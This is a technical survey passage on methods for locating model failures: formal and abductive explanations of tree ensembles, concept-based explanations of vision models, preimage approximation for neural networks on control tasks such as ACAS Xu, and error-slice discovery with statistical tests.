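Morales and colleagues explain a prediction by finding a counterfactual, a nearby input that the model classifies differently. Their program starts with a small neighbourhood around the original input and uses a SAT solver to check whether the model returns another class anywhere inside it. If not, the program widens the neighbourhood by 1% and checks again, repeating this until it finds a different prediction.

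For the alarm at 45 degrees, a search that starts with a margin of 1 degree would take 162 widenings to reach a margin of just over 5 degrees, where it finds that 50 is "unsafe". The previous query proved that this margin is within 1% of the smallest that contains a change of class. That guarantee holds only if the first neighbourhood contains no change of class.

With several features, "smallest" means that the largest change to any one feature is as small as possible, even if many features change. In one example from the paper, seven measurements had to change together to flip a diagnosis.

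That example comes from a dataset of breast masses with 30 numerical features. Morales and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees, each up to ten levels deep, on half the data and tested it on the other half. It misclassified 17 test cases. According to the paper, correcting these errors would require raising "worst concavity", a measure of how deeply the outlines of cell nuclei are indented, by 5 to 10% of its range. Two other features that LIME rated as important showed no consistent pattern.

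A common direction of change is a useful clue to where the errors lie relative to the forest's decision boundary, but it isn't a way to correct the forest. A clinician can't raise a patient's measurement to get the right diagnosis. The common direction also doesn't define a failing region, because correctly classified patients may have similar values.

To compare the method with LIME and SHAP, Morales and colleagues ranked the features for every test case and counted how often each one appeared near the top. Both tools consistently ranked "worst concavity", "mean concave points" and "worst concave points" highly. But in the solver's counterfactuals for correctly classified cases, the changes that flipped the prediction often included very small changes to the two "concave points" features, while changes to "worst concavity" were larger. They conclude that doctors should measure the two "concave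 points" features very precisely, and that an engineer could accept a less accurate sensor for "worst concavity".

LIME and SHAP don't provide those margins, but the engineer should still use the margins carefully. Each counterfactual can change several features at once, so a margin read from one feature's chart is not a safe tolerance when the other measurements also contain errors. The proved neighbourhood around each patient is safer because it allows all the features to vary together. The comparison doesn't show that LIME and SHAP were wrong, since a feature can be important to a prediction even if changing another feature would flip the prediction more easily.

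Morales and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset, ran no user study, and built a program that does not distinguish features people can change from those they can't. Its explanation for a patient could be that the result would differ if she were younger. They note that earlier work handled this problem by protecting chosen features.

### Feature values that force an output

A counterfactual shows one place where the output changes. An abductive explanation instead identifies feature values that keep the output the same. For an input $v$ with output $c$, it is a set $X$ of features such that

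$$x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = c \quad \text{for every possible input } x$$

and no feature can be dropped from $X$ without breaking this guarantee. "Smallest" is in this sense only, so another explanation of the same output may use fewer features. Some authors call these prime implicant explanations or sufficient reasons, as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes.

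The condition on the left defines a region, and the guarantee means that the region's purity for output $c$ is 100%. Suppose a model labels a member of Congress "Democrat" if the member opposed the fee freeze, or both supported the budget and opposed aid to El Salvador. For a member who did all three, the label has two abductive explanations: the vote on the freeze alone, and the other two votes together. Of the eight possible combinations of votes, the first explanation covers four and the second covers two. They overlap in one, so together they cover all five combinations that the model labels "Democrat".

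A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while the rest stay fixed. In this example, the freeze and budget votes form one contrastive explanation, and the freeze and aid votes form another. Each contains at least one vote from every abductive explanation, because otherwise some abductive explanation would remain intact and force the same output.

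This is the relationship between contradictions and repairs described earlier, except that the model is fixed and only the input values can be removed. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that abductive explanations are minimal unsatisfiable sets of this kind and contrastive explanations are minimal correction sets. Programs can therefore use existing methods for one kind of explanation to list the other.

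These regions explain the model's outputs directly but its errors only indirectly. For the three-tree alarm, an explanation that fixes the temperature at 45 also holds for every other temperature between the thresholds of 35 and 50. The alarm outputs "safe" throughout that range, but this violates the engineers' requirement only at 40 and above.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, computed abductive explanations for forests of sizes common in practice. Their SAT-based method significantly outperformed existing heuristic methods in the vast majority of their examples. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) also covers a stricter version, the majority explanation, whose feature values must guarantee the same vote from every tree in some fixed majority. This guarantees the forest's output, but it can require more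 features than necessary, because the output may stay the same even when different trees make up the majority for different inputs.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) replaced the proof with a test that works on any model. The program hides features one at a time by setting them to their average values, each time choosing the feature whose removal least reduces the model's score. It then builds a set from the features it hid last, making the set just large enough to keep the original decision. It hides that set and looks for another among the remaining features. In one beer review, it found three separate groups of words, each sufficient for the model to predict a positive aroma rating.

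Such a set preserves the decision when the other features have average values, but other values might change it. An abductive explanation, by contrast, guarantees the output throughout a region. But the program needs only the model's outputs, and Carter and colleagues applied it to neural networks for text, images and DNA, then grouped similar sets across many inputs.

### From features to concepts

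An abductive explanation for an image classifier is a list of pixels, which is hard to interpret and, for large networks, hard for solvers to compute. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead uses concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "harbour" or "forest".

A network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and the last part of the network uses the embedding to predict a class. To locate a concept in the embedding, Canizales and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to give images and matching captions similar embeddings. They average CLIP's embeddings of several captions about the concept, then learn a linear map between CLIP's embeddings and those of the network they want to explain. They can then erase the concept from an image's embedding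 and see whether the predicted class changes.

A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the output even if any of the other concepts in the vocabulary are erased. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone is enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the output.

Checking every combination of 300 concepts would be impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original class. This reduces each check to one run of the network. Their experiments support the assumption, but the result is a proof about the network only if the assumption holds.

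They then looked for explanations of a behaviour, meaning a group of images with the same true label and the same output, such as lakes that a model labels "pasture". The experiments covered five models and two datasets, one of animals and vehicles and one of satellite images. To test whether explanations generalise, they randomly split the images of one behaviour into two groups and listed the most frequent explanations in each. The score is the number of explanations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of five share four explanations, the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

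In most cases, the most frequent explanations had similar scores for errors and correct outputs. For most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, even though the search had found hundreds or thousands. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones.

Canizales and colleagues argue that so much overlap could hardly arise by chance, but a systematic mistake would also recur in both groups. The most common explanations for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and those for lakes misclassified as forest included the combination of "smoke", "rat" and "duck". The classifier may depend on irrelevant features, or the method may be attaching the wrong names to directions in the embedding. Canizales and colleagues raise a similar possibility, suggesting that the linear maps might be why one family of networks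 had the least plausible explanations.

Stability within a behaviour also doesn't establish a failing region. Each explanation concerns altered versions of one image's embedding, not every image that shows the concept. Even if "harbour" is sufficient for the output "ship" in one photograph, the model might still correctly label another photograph with a harbour as "truck". When Canizales and colleagues mixed images from several behaviours, individual explanations applied to a much smaller share of the images, which suggests that the explanations are specific to their behaviours. To learn whether a concept predicts errors, a developer would have to collect images that show it, including ones the model gets right, and measure the error gap.

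## Mapping safe and unsafe inputs of neural networks

A tree ensemble's output is constant inside each of its boxes, so a solver can list its failing regions exactly. A neural network, which has no such boxes, passes numbers through layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum $z$ of the numbers it receives. In the most common design, the neuron then outputs $\max(z, 0)$, a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The neuron is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" otherwise. The network's output changes continuously with its input, and the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces that can lie at any angle.

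The preimage of a set of outputs $O$ is the set of all inputs in a chosen domain $D$ that the network maps into $O$:

$$f_D^{-1}(O) = \{x \in D : f(x) \in O\}$$

If $O$ contains the outputs that a specification accepts, the preimage of $O$ is the safe region and the rest of the domain is the failing region. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call computing the safe region AllDNN-Verification, where DNN stands for deep neural network.

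For example, let $x$ be a machine's temperature relative to normal, between −10 and 10 degrees. A network with one ReLU computes $f(x) = 4 - \max(x, 0)$ and labels the machine "safe" when the result is at least 0. The preimage of "safe" is the interval from −10 to 4.

### Finding one failure or all of them

Ordinary verification determines whether any input violates a specification. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network once. Problems whose solutions are easy to check form the class NP. To map every violation, a program has to keep searching until none are left, as Gisolfi's program did for tree ensembles.

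Marzari and colleagues argue that the extra work is worthwhile because a single counterexample doesn't show how much of the domain is unsafe. A verifier may return "unsafe" both for a network that fails only in a tiny area around the counterexample and for one that fails across much of the domain.

The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting how many assignments make a Boolean formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, because anyone who had the complete preimage could measure its size. Researchers therefore don't expect an exact method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

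#P-hardness is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to map, especially if most of its neurons stay on or stay off throughout the domain. It also doesn't rule out estimates from random samples. Marzari and colleagues estimated the safe share of a domain from a million random inputs, which took about half a second per network. Such an estimate doesn't show where the failures are, and it can miss very rare ones.

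### Splitting the domain exactly

The simplest exact method cuts the domain in half and runs a verifier on each part. If a part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the method records it. Otherwise, it cuts that part again.

Suppose the original alarm, which is wrong from 40 up to 50 degrees, operates between 0 and 80. The first cut, at 40, leaves a safe lower half and a mixed upper half. Cutting the upper half at 60 separates a safe interval from a mixed one between 40 and 60, and cutting the mixed interval at 50 isolates the failing region.

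With two sensors and a slanted boundary, no finite collection of boxes fits exactly, so the program has to stop at some minimum box size. The verifier also has to check each box separately. Marzari and colleagues report that exact counting took 196 to 234 minutes for three networks with just two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons.

*Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Matoba and Fleuret, 2020) splits the domain by neurons instead. Once every neuron's on or off state is fixed, the network is linear, so the program can compute slanted boundaries exactly. The resulting regions are polytopes, which are bounded and have flat faces. This is difficult because 20 neurons have over a million possible combinations of states, and each additional neuron doubles that number.

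### Polytopes with a proof

Sound approximations avoid this growth by giving up some coverage or purity. An under-approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, so its purity is 100%, but it may miss some of them. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so its coverage is 100%, but it may include other inputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compute both by replacing each uncertain ReLU with two straight lines. If a neuron's sum $z$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

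$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the temperature example, $l = -10$ and $u = 10$, so the upper line is $(x + 10)/2$. Substituting it for the ReLU gives

$$f(x) \;\ge\; 4 - \frac{x + 10}{2} = -1 - \frac{x}{2}$$

The right-hand side is at least 0 when $x \le -2$, so the interval from −10 to −2 is certainly in the preimage, although it covers only 8 of the preimage's 14 degrees. The lower line with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $f(x) \le 4 - x/2$, so any input above 8 is certainly outside the preimage. The approximation leaves the inputs between −2 and 8 undecided.

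PREMAP then splits the domain at 0, where the neuron switches on. Below 0 the neuron is off, so the output is always 4 and every input is safe. Above 0 the neuron outputs $x$, so inputs up to 4 are safe. Together, the safe inputs from the two parts form the exact preimage.

In a larger network, the program propagates such lines backward through all the layers. Each condition on the output becomes a linear inequality on the input, and together the inequalities define a polytope. PREMAP adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to improve the fit, finds the part of the domain with the largest remaining gap, and splits it on an input or a neuron. A user can stop at any time and still have a valid approximation.

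Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network with two inputs and 20 neurons that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The exact method took an average of 3,175 seconds per lot and needed 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds.

INVPROP, the method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023), originally computed only over-approximations. It uses the required output to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. On the parking task, its over-approximations were tighter than PREMAP's and faster to compute. But on a controller for landing a spacecraft, a later version of INVPROP needed 325 seconds and 256 polytopes to cover about 76% of the preimage, while PREMAP needed 8 seconds and 12 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses where to split.

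Using an over-approximation and an under-approximation together is useful when a network has to flag unfamiliar inputs. Any input outside an over-approximation of the "familiar" region is a certified outlier. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the improved version PREMAP2, added an under-approximation to also certify inputs that the network will accept. On a network with two inputs, computing both took less than ten seconds.

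PREMAP proves that every input in its under-approximation gives the specified output, but it estimates coverage from random samples. For one image of a handwritten digit, a leading verifier could not decide within its time limit whether small changes could alter the prediction. PREMAP returned two polytopes of correctly classified inputs that covered 100% of the allowed changes, up to sampling error. This doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a counterexample could lie in a gap too small for the samples to hit.

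### Conditions from patterns of active neurons

The on and off states of neurons can also describe a region. Prophecy, the tool in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), starts from an input and records which neurons are on. It then looks for a smaller pattern of states that still guarantees the output, using a solver to check that no input with this pattern gives a different output. In the temperature example, the neuron being off guarantees the output "safe", and this state translates into the input condition "below normal temperature".

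If a pattern specifies the state of every neuron up to some layer, the matching inputs form a single polytope. Prophecy can also search for patterns in one hidden layer by training a decision tree on recorded neuron states and checking the tree's rules with a solver. These patterns can cover more inputs, but the region they define may consist of many separate pieces that are hard to describe in terms of the input attributes.

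Prophecy builds regions around observed behaviour, so it can explain why a group of inputs gets the same output without mapping the whole preimage. As with the abductive explanations in the previous section, a guaranteed output may still be wrong.

### How many samples replace a proof

Sampling methods accept a small, controlled amount of impurity. Suppose the network behaves correctly on a share $p$ of a region. The chance that $n$ independent random inputs from the region all give correct outputs is $p^n$. If $p$ is below the required purity $R$, this chance is below $R^n$. To keep it below a chosen level $\delta$, we need $R^n \le \delta$, and taking logarithms gives

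$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

The inequality reverses because $\ln R$ is negative. For 99% purity at 99% confidence, $R = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so $n$ must be at least $4.605/0.01005 = 458.2$. A region therefore passes if 459 samples contain no failures. The 99% confidence level means that a region less than 99% pure would pass the test less than 1% of the time.

Testing many regions makes mistakes more likely. If a program tests 1,000 regions whose purity is just under 99%, about ten will pass. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 1%, it can divide $\delta$ by the number of regions, $m$:

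$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/m)}{\ln R}$$

For 1,000 regions this gives 1,146 samples per region, only two and a half times as many as before. The number $m$ has to include every region tested, not just those that passed, because each test is another chance for an impure region to pass.

Marzari and colleagues use a correction of this kind in ε-ProVe, a program that runs the network on random inputs from a box. It labels the box safe if every output is acceptable and unsafe if every output is unacceptable. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and tests the parts, down to a minimum size. It needs about 3,200 samples per box for 99.9% confidence that all the labeled regions, up to 10,000 of them, are at least 99.5% pure. The experiments used 3,500.

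This approach can produce thousands of small boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduced RF-ProVe to get fewer, larger boxes. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them and trains many shallow decision trees on the results. Each leaf that contains only inputs from the preimage becomes a candidate box. RF-ProVe then draws new samples from each box and discards the box if any sample falls outside the preimage. For the spacecraft controller, this filter reduced the boxes' error rate from 3.54% to 0.3% and their number from 190 to 42.

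RF-ProVe's guarantee is weaker than described. It calculates its sample size with the formula for testing a single region, which gives 1,379 samples at its settings, but it may test thousands of candidate regions. It also skips drawing fresh samples when a leaf already contains enough training points. The tree's training procedure placed the leaf's edges to exclude failures among those same points, so they are not an independent test.

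When boxes overlap, their combined purity can be lower than the purity of each box. Suppose a network fails only below 1 and above 100, and one box covers 0 to 100 while another covers 1 to 101. Each box is 99% pure, but together they cover 101 units, two of which fail, so their combined purity is about 98%. The measured error rates stayed within the 0.5% limit on every task, but the formula alone doesn't ensure this.

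### Results on aircraft and control tasks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a standard benchmark for verifying neural networks. It consists of 45 small networks, each of which takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One specification, Property 2, requires that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

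Marzari and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on 32 of the networks that violate Property 2. It found between 601 and 2,875 safe regions per network in 4 to 28 seconds. These regions covered 95% to 99.6% of the domain, which was within 3% of the safe share estimated from a million random inputs.

The broadest comparison of the methods instead uses VCAS, a related set of networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, and three control tasks. Cartpole involves balancing a pole on a cart, Lunarlander landing a spacecraft, and Dubinsrejoin returning an aircraft to formation. Marzari and colleagues set coverage targets of 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two, and reported these results:

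| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
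| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe never needed more regions than the other approximate methods, and it was the only one to reach the target on Dubinsrejoin. Its advantage over proof-based methods is less certain because the comparison left out PREMAP2. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 covered 77.6% of the same Cartpole preimage with about 16 subregions in 21 seconds. It was slower than RF-ProVe but used fewer regions, and it proved every input in them correct.

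The number of regions is also an imperfect measure of how easy a map is to read. Marzari and colleagues describe all the methods as using boxes with sides parallel to the axes, but PREMAP's polytopes can have slanted faces. A box gives a range for each attribute, which is easier to check by hand than inequalities that combine several attributes.

### Failures inside a region labelled safe

An impurity limit of 0.5% can still be large compared with the share of inputs that fail. One ACAS Xu network violates Property 2 on about 0.75% of the domain, and ε-ProVe's safe regions cover 97.47% of the domain. The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of those regions to be unsafe, so they could contain about two thirds of all the violations. The remaining 2.53% of the domain doesn't locate the failures precisely either, since at least 70% of it is safe.

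In practice the impurity may be much lower. Marzari and colleagues used an exact method to check all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for a small network. Only two contained violations, which took up less than 0.05% of either box. But a domain can contain failures even if every sample is safe. If a network failed on 0.02% of a domain, 3,500 samples would miss every failure about half the time. ε-ProVe would then label the whole domain safe, and the formal statement that at least 99.5% of it is safe would still be true. Marzari and colleagues used a formal verifier to confirm the result for one ACAS Xu network that ε-ProVe had labelled entirely safe.

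The RF-ProVe paper argues that a very small error is worth accepting when no map could be made without it. This is reasonable if engineers use the map to find problems or compare networks. It is harder to justify if an aircraft will rely on every input in a "safe" region being safe, because the remaining failures could include the encounters most likely to end in a collision.

### Volume and frequency

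Like BoxQTE for tree ensembles, all of these methods measure volume by default, although aircraft don't meet at uniformly random distances and angles.

PREMAP2 lets users weight inputs by how likely or important they are. Björklund and colleagues used this to compare a network's income predictions for men and women, taking the weights from a statistical model of the population. On average, the network predicted a high income for between 66.9% and 68.5% of men and between 51.1% and 53.2% of women. They conclude that the gap exceeds their fairness limit of 15 percentage points, but with these figures it could be anywhere from 13.7 to 17.4 points, so it may be below the limit.

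Weights help only if the user knows how often each kind of input occurs. They also make the estimates less precise, because most uniform samples fall where real cases are rare. In the income example, weighting cut the effective sample size to 4 to 7% of the actual number of samples. For the sampling methods, a more direct solution is to draw test inputs from actual use. The derivation of 459 doesn't require uniform samples, so the same rule would then put an upper limit on the share of a region's real cases that fail.

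### Coverage in many dimensions

The sampling methods also have theoretical guarantees of coverage, but the experiments did not meet their conditions. The guarantee for ε-ProVe requires the smallest box to fill a larger share of the domain than the permitted impurity, which was 0.5%. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive splits, which can produce boxes that fill less than 0.0004%. For RF-ProVe on Cartpole, which has four inputs, the theorem would require more than 1.4 billion training samples at the precision of a five-level tree, but the experiment used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimates from random samples.

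The guarantees also weaken quickly as inputs are added. For $d$ inputs, ε-ProVe is guaranteed to cover at least $((k-2)/k)^d$ of the safe region, if that region can be divided into boxes whose sides are at least $k$ times the minimum length. With $k = 10$, the guaranteed coverage is 33% for five inputs but 0.7% for 22, the number in a robot-navigation network that Marzari and colleagues tested.

Marzari and colleagues did not test RF-ProVe on images. They argue that regions of pixel values have no clear meaning for a safety analysis, and that images would make the test harder without adding insight, because existing methods already struggle with Dubinsrejoin. The point about meaning is fair, since few people could interpret a list of thousands of pixel ranges. They did test synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs, where coverage stayed above 75% and error below 5%, but even a small colour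 image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

Björklund and colleagues make images manageable by letting only a small patch vary, like a sticker on a traffic sign. They tried patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and gave each run ten minutes to cover 90% of the preimage. For convolutional networks, a common design for images, PREMAP2 succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP. Such a region has a practical meaning, but it covers only one patch on one photograph and doesn't extend to all stop signs with stickers.

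Text poses a different problem because it is made of discrete words. Most points in a box drawn around a sentence's embedding would not correspond to any sentence, so the box's volume and purity would not show how often the model fails on real text.

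## Counting errors across named attributes

Many datasets record attributes that people can name, such as age, sex or occupation. If the data also include the correct answers, a developer can group the cases into slices by these attributes and compare the model's error rate across them. This works for any kind of model because all it needs from the model is its outputs. Unlike the volume of a region, these error rates are based on cases that actually occurred, but the method can't find failures where there are no data.

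*Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, gives an example with 16 loan applicants. A model uses sex, age, ethnicity and income to predict whether each applicant repaid. It gets 13 of the 16 right: all seven women but only six of the nine men.

| Slice | Applicants | Errors | Error rate | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | 3 | 19% | 0 |
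| Women | 7 | 0 | 0% | −0.19 |
| Men | 9 | 3 | 33% | 0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.15 |
| Men aged 30 to 50 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.31 |
| European men | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.31 |

The last two slices have the same error rate and share one error, on a European man aged 30 to 50. The model would have refused both of the misjudged European men, but both repaid. Of the two misjudged men aged 30 to 50, one is a wrongful refusal and the other is an approval of someone who didn't repay. A single fault in the model could more easily explain the two errors on European men than the two on men aged 30 to 50.

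The model may treat women badly even though its accuracy for them is perfect. Godfrey and colleagues also give a hypothetical figure for how much each refused applicant's income would have to rise for the model to approve the loan. The average is 45.2 for women and 24.9 for men, in the table's units of income. Counting errors would not reveal this difference.

### How easily chance produces a bad slice

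Suppose the model's three errors had fallen on applicants at random. There are 560 ways to choose three people from 16, and 84 of them choose only men:

$$\frac{\binom{9}{3}}{\binom{16}{3}} = \frac{84}{560} = 0.15$$

All three errors would therefore fall among the men about one time in seven, even if the model were no worse for men than for women.

The 50% error rates are even weaker evidence because they are the highest among several slices. Ten slices, not counting the whole table, contain at least four applicants. In 241 of the 560 possible placements of the errors, or 43%, at least one of those ten has an error rate of 50% or more. Someone who searches the whole table for a slice with a high error rate will therefore often find one that arose by chance.

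### The lattice of combinations

Each slice in the table fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. Sex has two values here, and age and ethnicity have three each, so there are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations, including the one that leaves everything open. In general, if attribute $j$ has $d_j$ values, the number of combinations is

$$\prod_j (d_j + 1)$$

With 14 attributes of ten values each, this is about 380 trillion.

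These combinations form a lattice, a hierarchy in which each level adds one condition. "Men aged 30 to 50" is one level below both "men" and "aged 30 to 50". Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so once a slice has fewer people than a chosen minimum, called the minimum support, a program can skip every slice beneath it. Only three men in the loan table are over 50, so with a minimum support of four, the program can discard that slice and all its subdivisions by ethnicity. Of the 48 combinations, 11 meet the minimum.

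Error rates can rise or fall as a slice is subdivided. The model is wrong about 17% of Hispanic applicants, 33% of Hispanic men, and 50% of Hispanic men aged 30 to 50, but it is right about the only Hispanic man under 30. An ordinary error rate for a slice therefore doesn't justify skipping its subdivisions.

### Slice Finder

Ranking slices by error rate alone would favour tiny ones, so most methods also take size into account. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced Slice Finder, which compares the losses in a slice $S$ with those of everyone else, $S'$. If $\mu$ is the average loss in a group and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the effect size is

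$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

An effect size of 1 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. Men in the loan table have an effect size of about 1.

Slice Finder also applies Welch's t-test, which divides the difference by its estimated uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S| + \sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}}$$

The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the slice were no worse than the rest. For men it is about 0.04, which many researchers would call significant, but the exact calculation gave 0.15. The model made no errors on women, so their variance is zero, and the test treats their true error rate as known to be zero. The test would be more reliable with larger slices and a graded loss instead of one that only records right or wrong.

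The program searches the lattice starting with the slices that have the fewest conditions, and reports those that pass both tests. It doesn't subdivide a slice that passes. This keeps the list short, but if "men" passes, the program never examines "men aged 30 to 50".

Chung and colleagues tried it on a random forest that predicts income from census data on 30,000 people. The largest slice it found was married people, which covered nearly half of the data and had an effect size of 0.58. The next two were husbands and wives. Together these contain almost as many people as the married slice, so the three results are probably close to a single finding. Another version of the program trained a decision tree to separate errors from correct outputs. Its slices couldn't overlap, and of its top five, one contained only five people and another only seven.

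### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that refusing to subdivide a slice can hide the worst errors. Their program instead gives every slice a score and looks for the highest. If $\bar e$ is the average error overall, $\bar e_S$ the average error in the slice, and $n$ the number of cases, the score is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

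The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The user chooses the weight $\alpha$, which was 0.95 in most of the experiments. For men in the loan table, both $\bar e_S/\bar e$ and $n/|S|$ are 16/9, or 1.78, so the score is

$$0.95 \times 0.78 - 0.05 \times 0.78 = 0.70$$

For men aged 30 to 50, the error rate is 2.67 times the average and the whole table is four times as large as the slice:

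$$0.95 \times 1.67 - 0.05 \times 3 = 1.43$$

European men also score 1.43. Below a weight of about 0.71, the order reverses and men as a whole score higher. At a weight of 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as balanced, no slice can score above zero, because none can contain more than all of the errors. SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores, so it would return none.

To avoid scoring every slice, the program calculates the best score each one could have. A slice can't contain more people or more total error than any of the slices above it, which limits its score. If that limit is no better than the scores already found, the program skips the slice and everything beneath it. It can skip all subdivisions of "women" immediately, since they contain no errors.

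On census data with 14 attributes, SliceLine searched every level in at most 68 seconds. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million attribute values met the minimum support, and SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in less than 45 minutes. For three datasets with many correlated attributes or many common values, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit the search to three or four conditions. SliceLine's default minimum support is 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger, so it would report no slices on the loan table.

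### Other definitions of a bad slice

*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, introduced DivExplorer, a tool that reports every slice above a minimum support. For each slice, it calculates the divergence, which is the rate of some kind of error in the slice minus the overall rate. When the rate covers all errors, the divergence is the error gap.

One of the tests used COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The scores wrongly marked 8.8% of the people who did not reoffend as high risk. Among African-American men this false-positive rate was 15.0%, but it was 26.7% for those with more than three prior offences and 9.7% for those with none. A search that stopped at "African-American men" would have missed this difference. The highest rate that Pastor and colleagues give is 30.8%, for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior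 offences. They divided this group's divergence from the overall rate among its four conditions using Shapley values, the game-theory rule that SHAP also uses. The number of prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

Unlike Slice Finder, DivExplorer estimates uncertainty by first treating every possible error rate as equally likely, then updating on the data. For $k$ errors in $m$ cases, the estimated rate is $(k+1)/(m+2)$. In the loan table this gives 36% for men and 11% for women, with standard deviations of 14 and 10 percentage points. The difference between the rates is about 1.5 times its standard deviation, so this method avoids the t-test's false certainty about women's error rate.

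Subgroup discovery, an older branch of data mining, looks for groups in which any chosen property is unusual. A common measure multiplies a slice's share of the data by its error gap, so it ranks slices by their excess errors. At the overall rate of 3 in 16, the model would make 1.69 errors on the nine men, but it made three, an excess of 1.31. The excess for men aged 30 to 50 is 1.25, so this measure ranks men first, whereas SliceLine with a weight of 0.95 ranks them second. Other versions compare the mix of errors and can find a slice with ordinary accuracy where nearly all mistakes are wrongful refusals.

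Bias scan, from Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), compares a subgroup's outcomes with the probabilities that the model predicted for it. The odds of an outcome with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The scan looks for a subgroup whose true odds differ from the predicted odds by some constant factor $q$. If $y_i$ is 1 when the outcome occurred for person $i$ and 0 when it didn't, the score is

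$$\max_q \sum_{i \in S}\big[\,y_i \ln q - \ln(1 - p_i + q\,p_i)\,\big]$$

This score measures how much better the adjusted odds fit the data than the model's own odds. Suppose the model gives ten borrowers each a 20% chance of default and five of them default. The predicted odds are 1 to 4 and the observed odds are 1 to 1, so the best $q$ is 4 and the score is 2.2. With 100 borrowers in the same proportions, the score is 22, because more borrowers provide stronger evidence.

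A model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin toss will be wrong about half the time, but bias scan won't count this as bias. It would flag a subgroup where the model was confident and often wrong. Bias scan is therefore useful for telling a faulty model from a difficult problem, but a user who wants to know where errors are common still needs the error rate.

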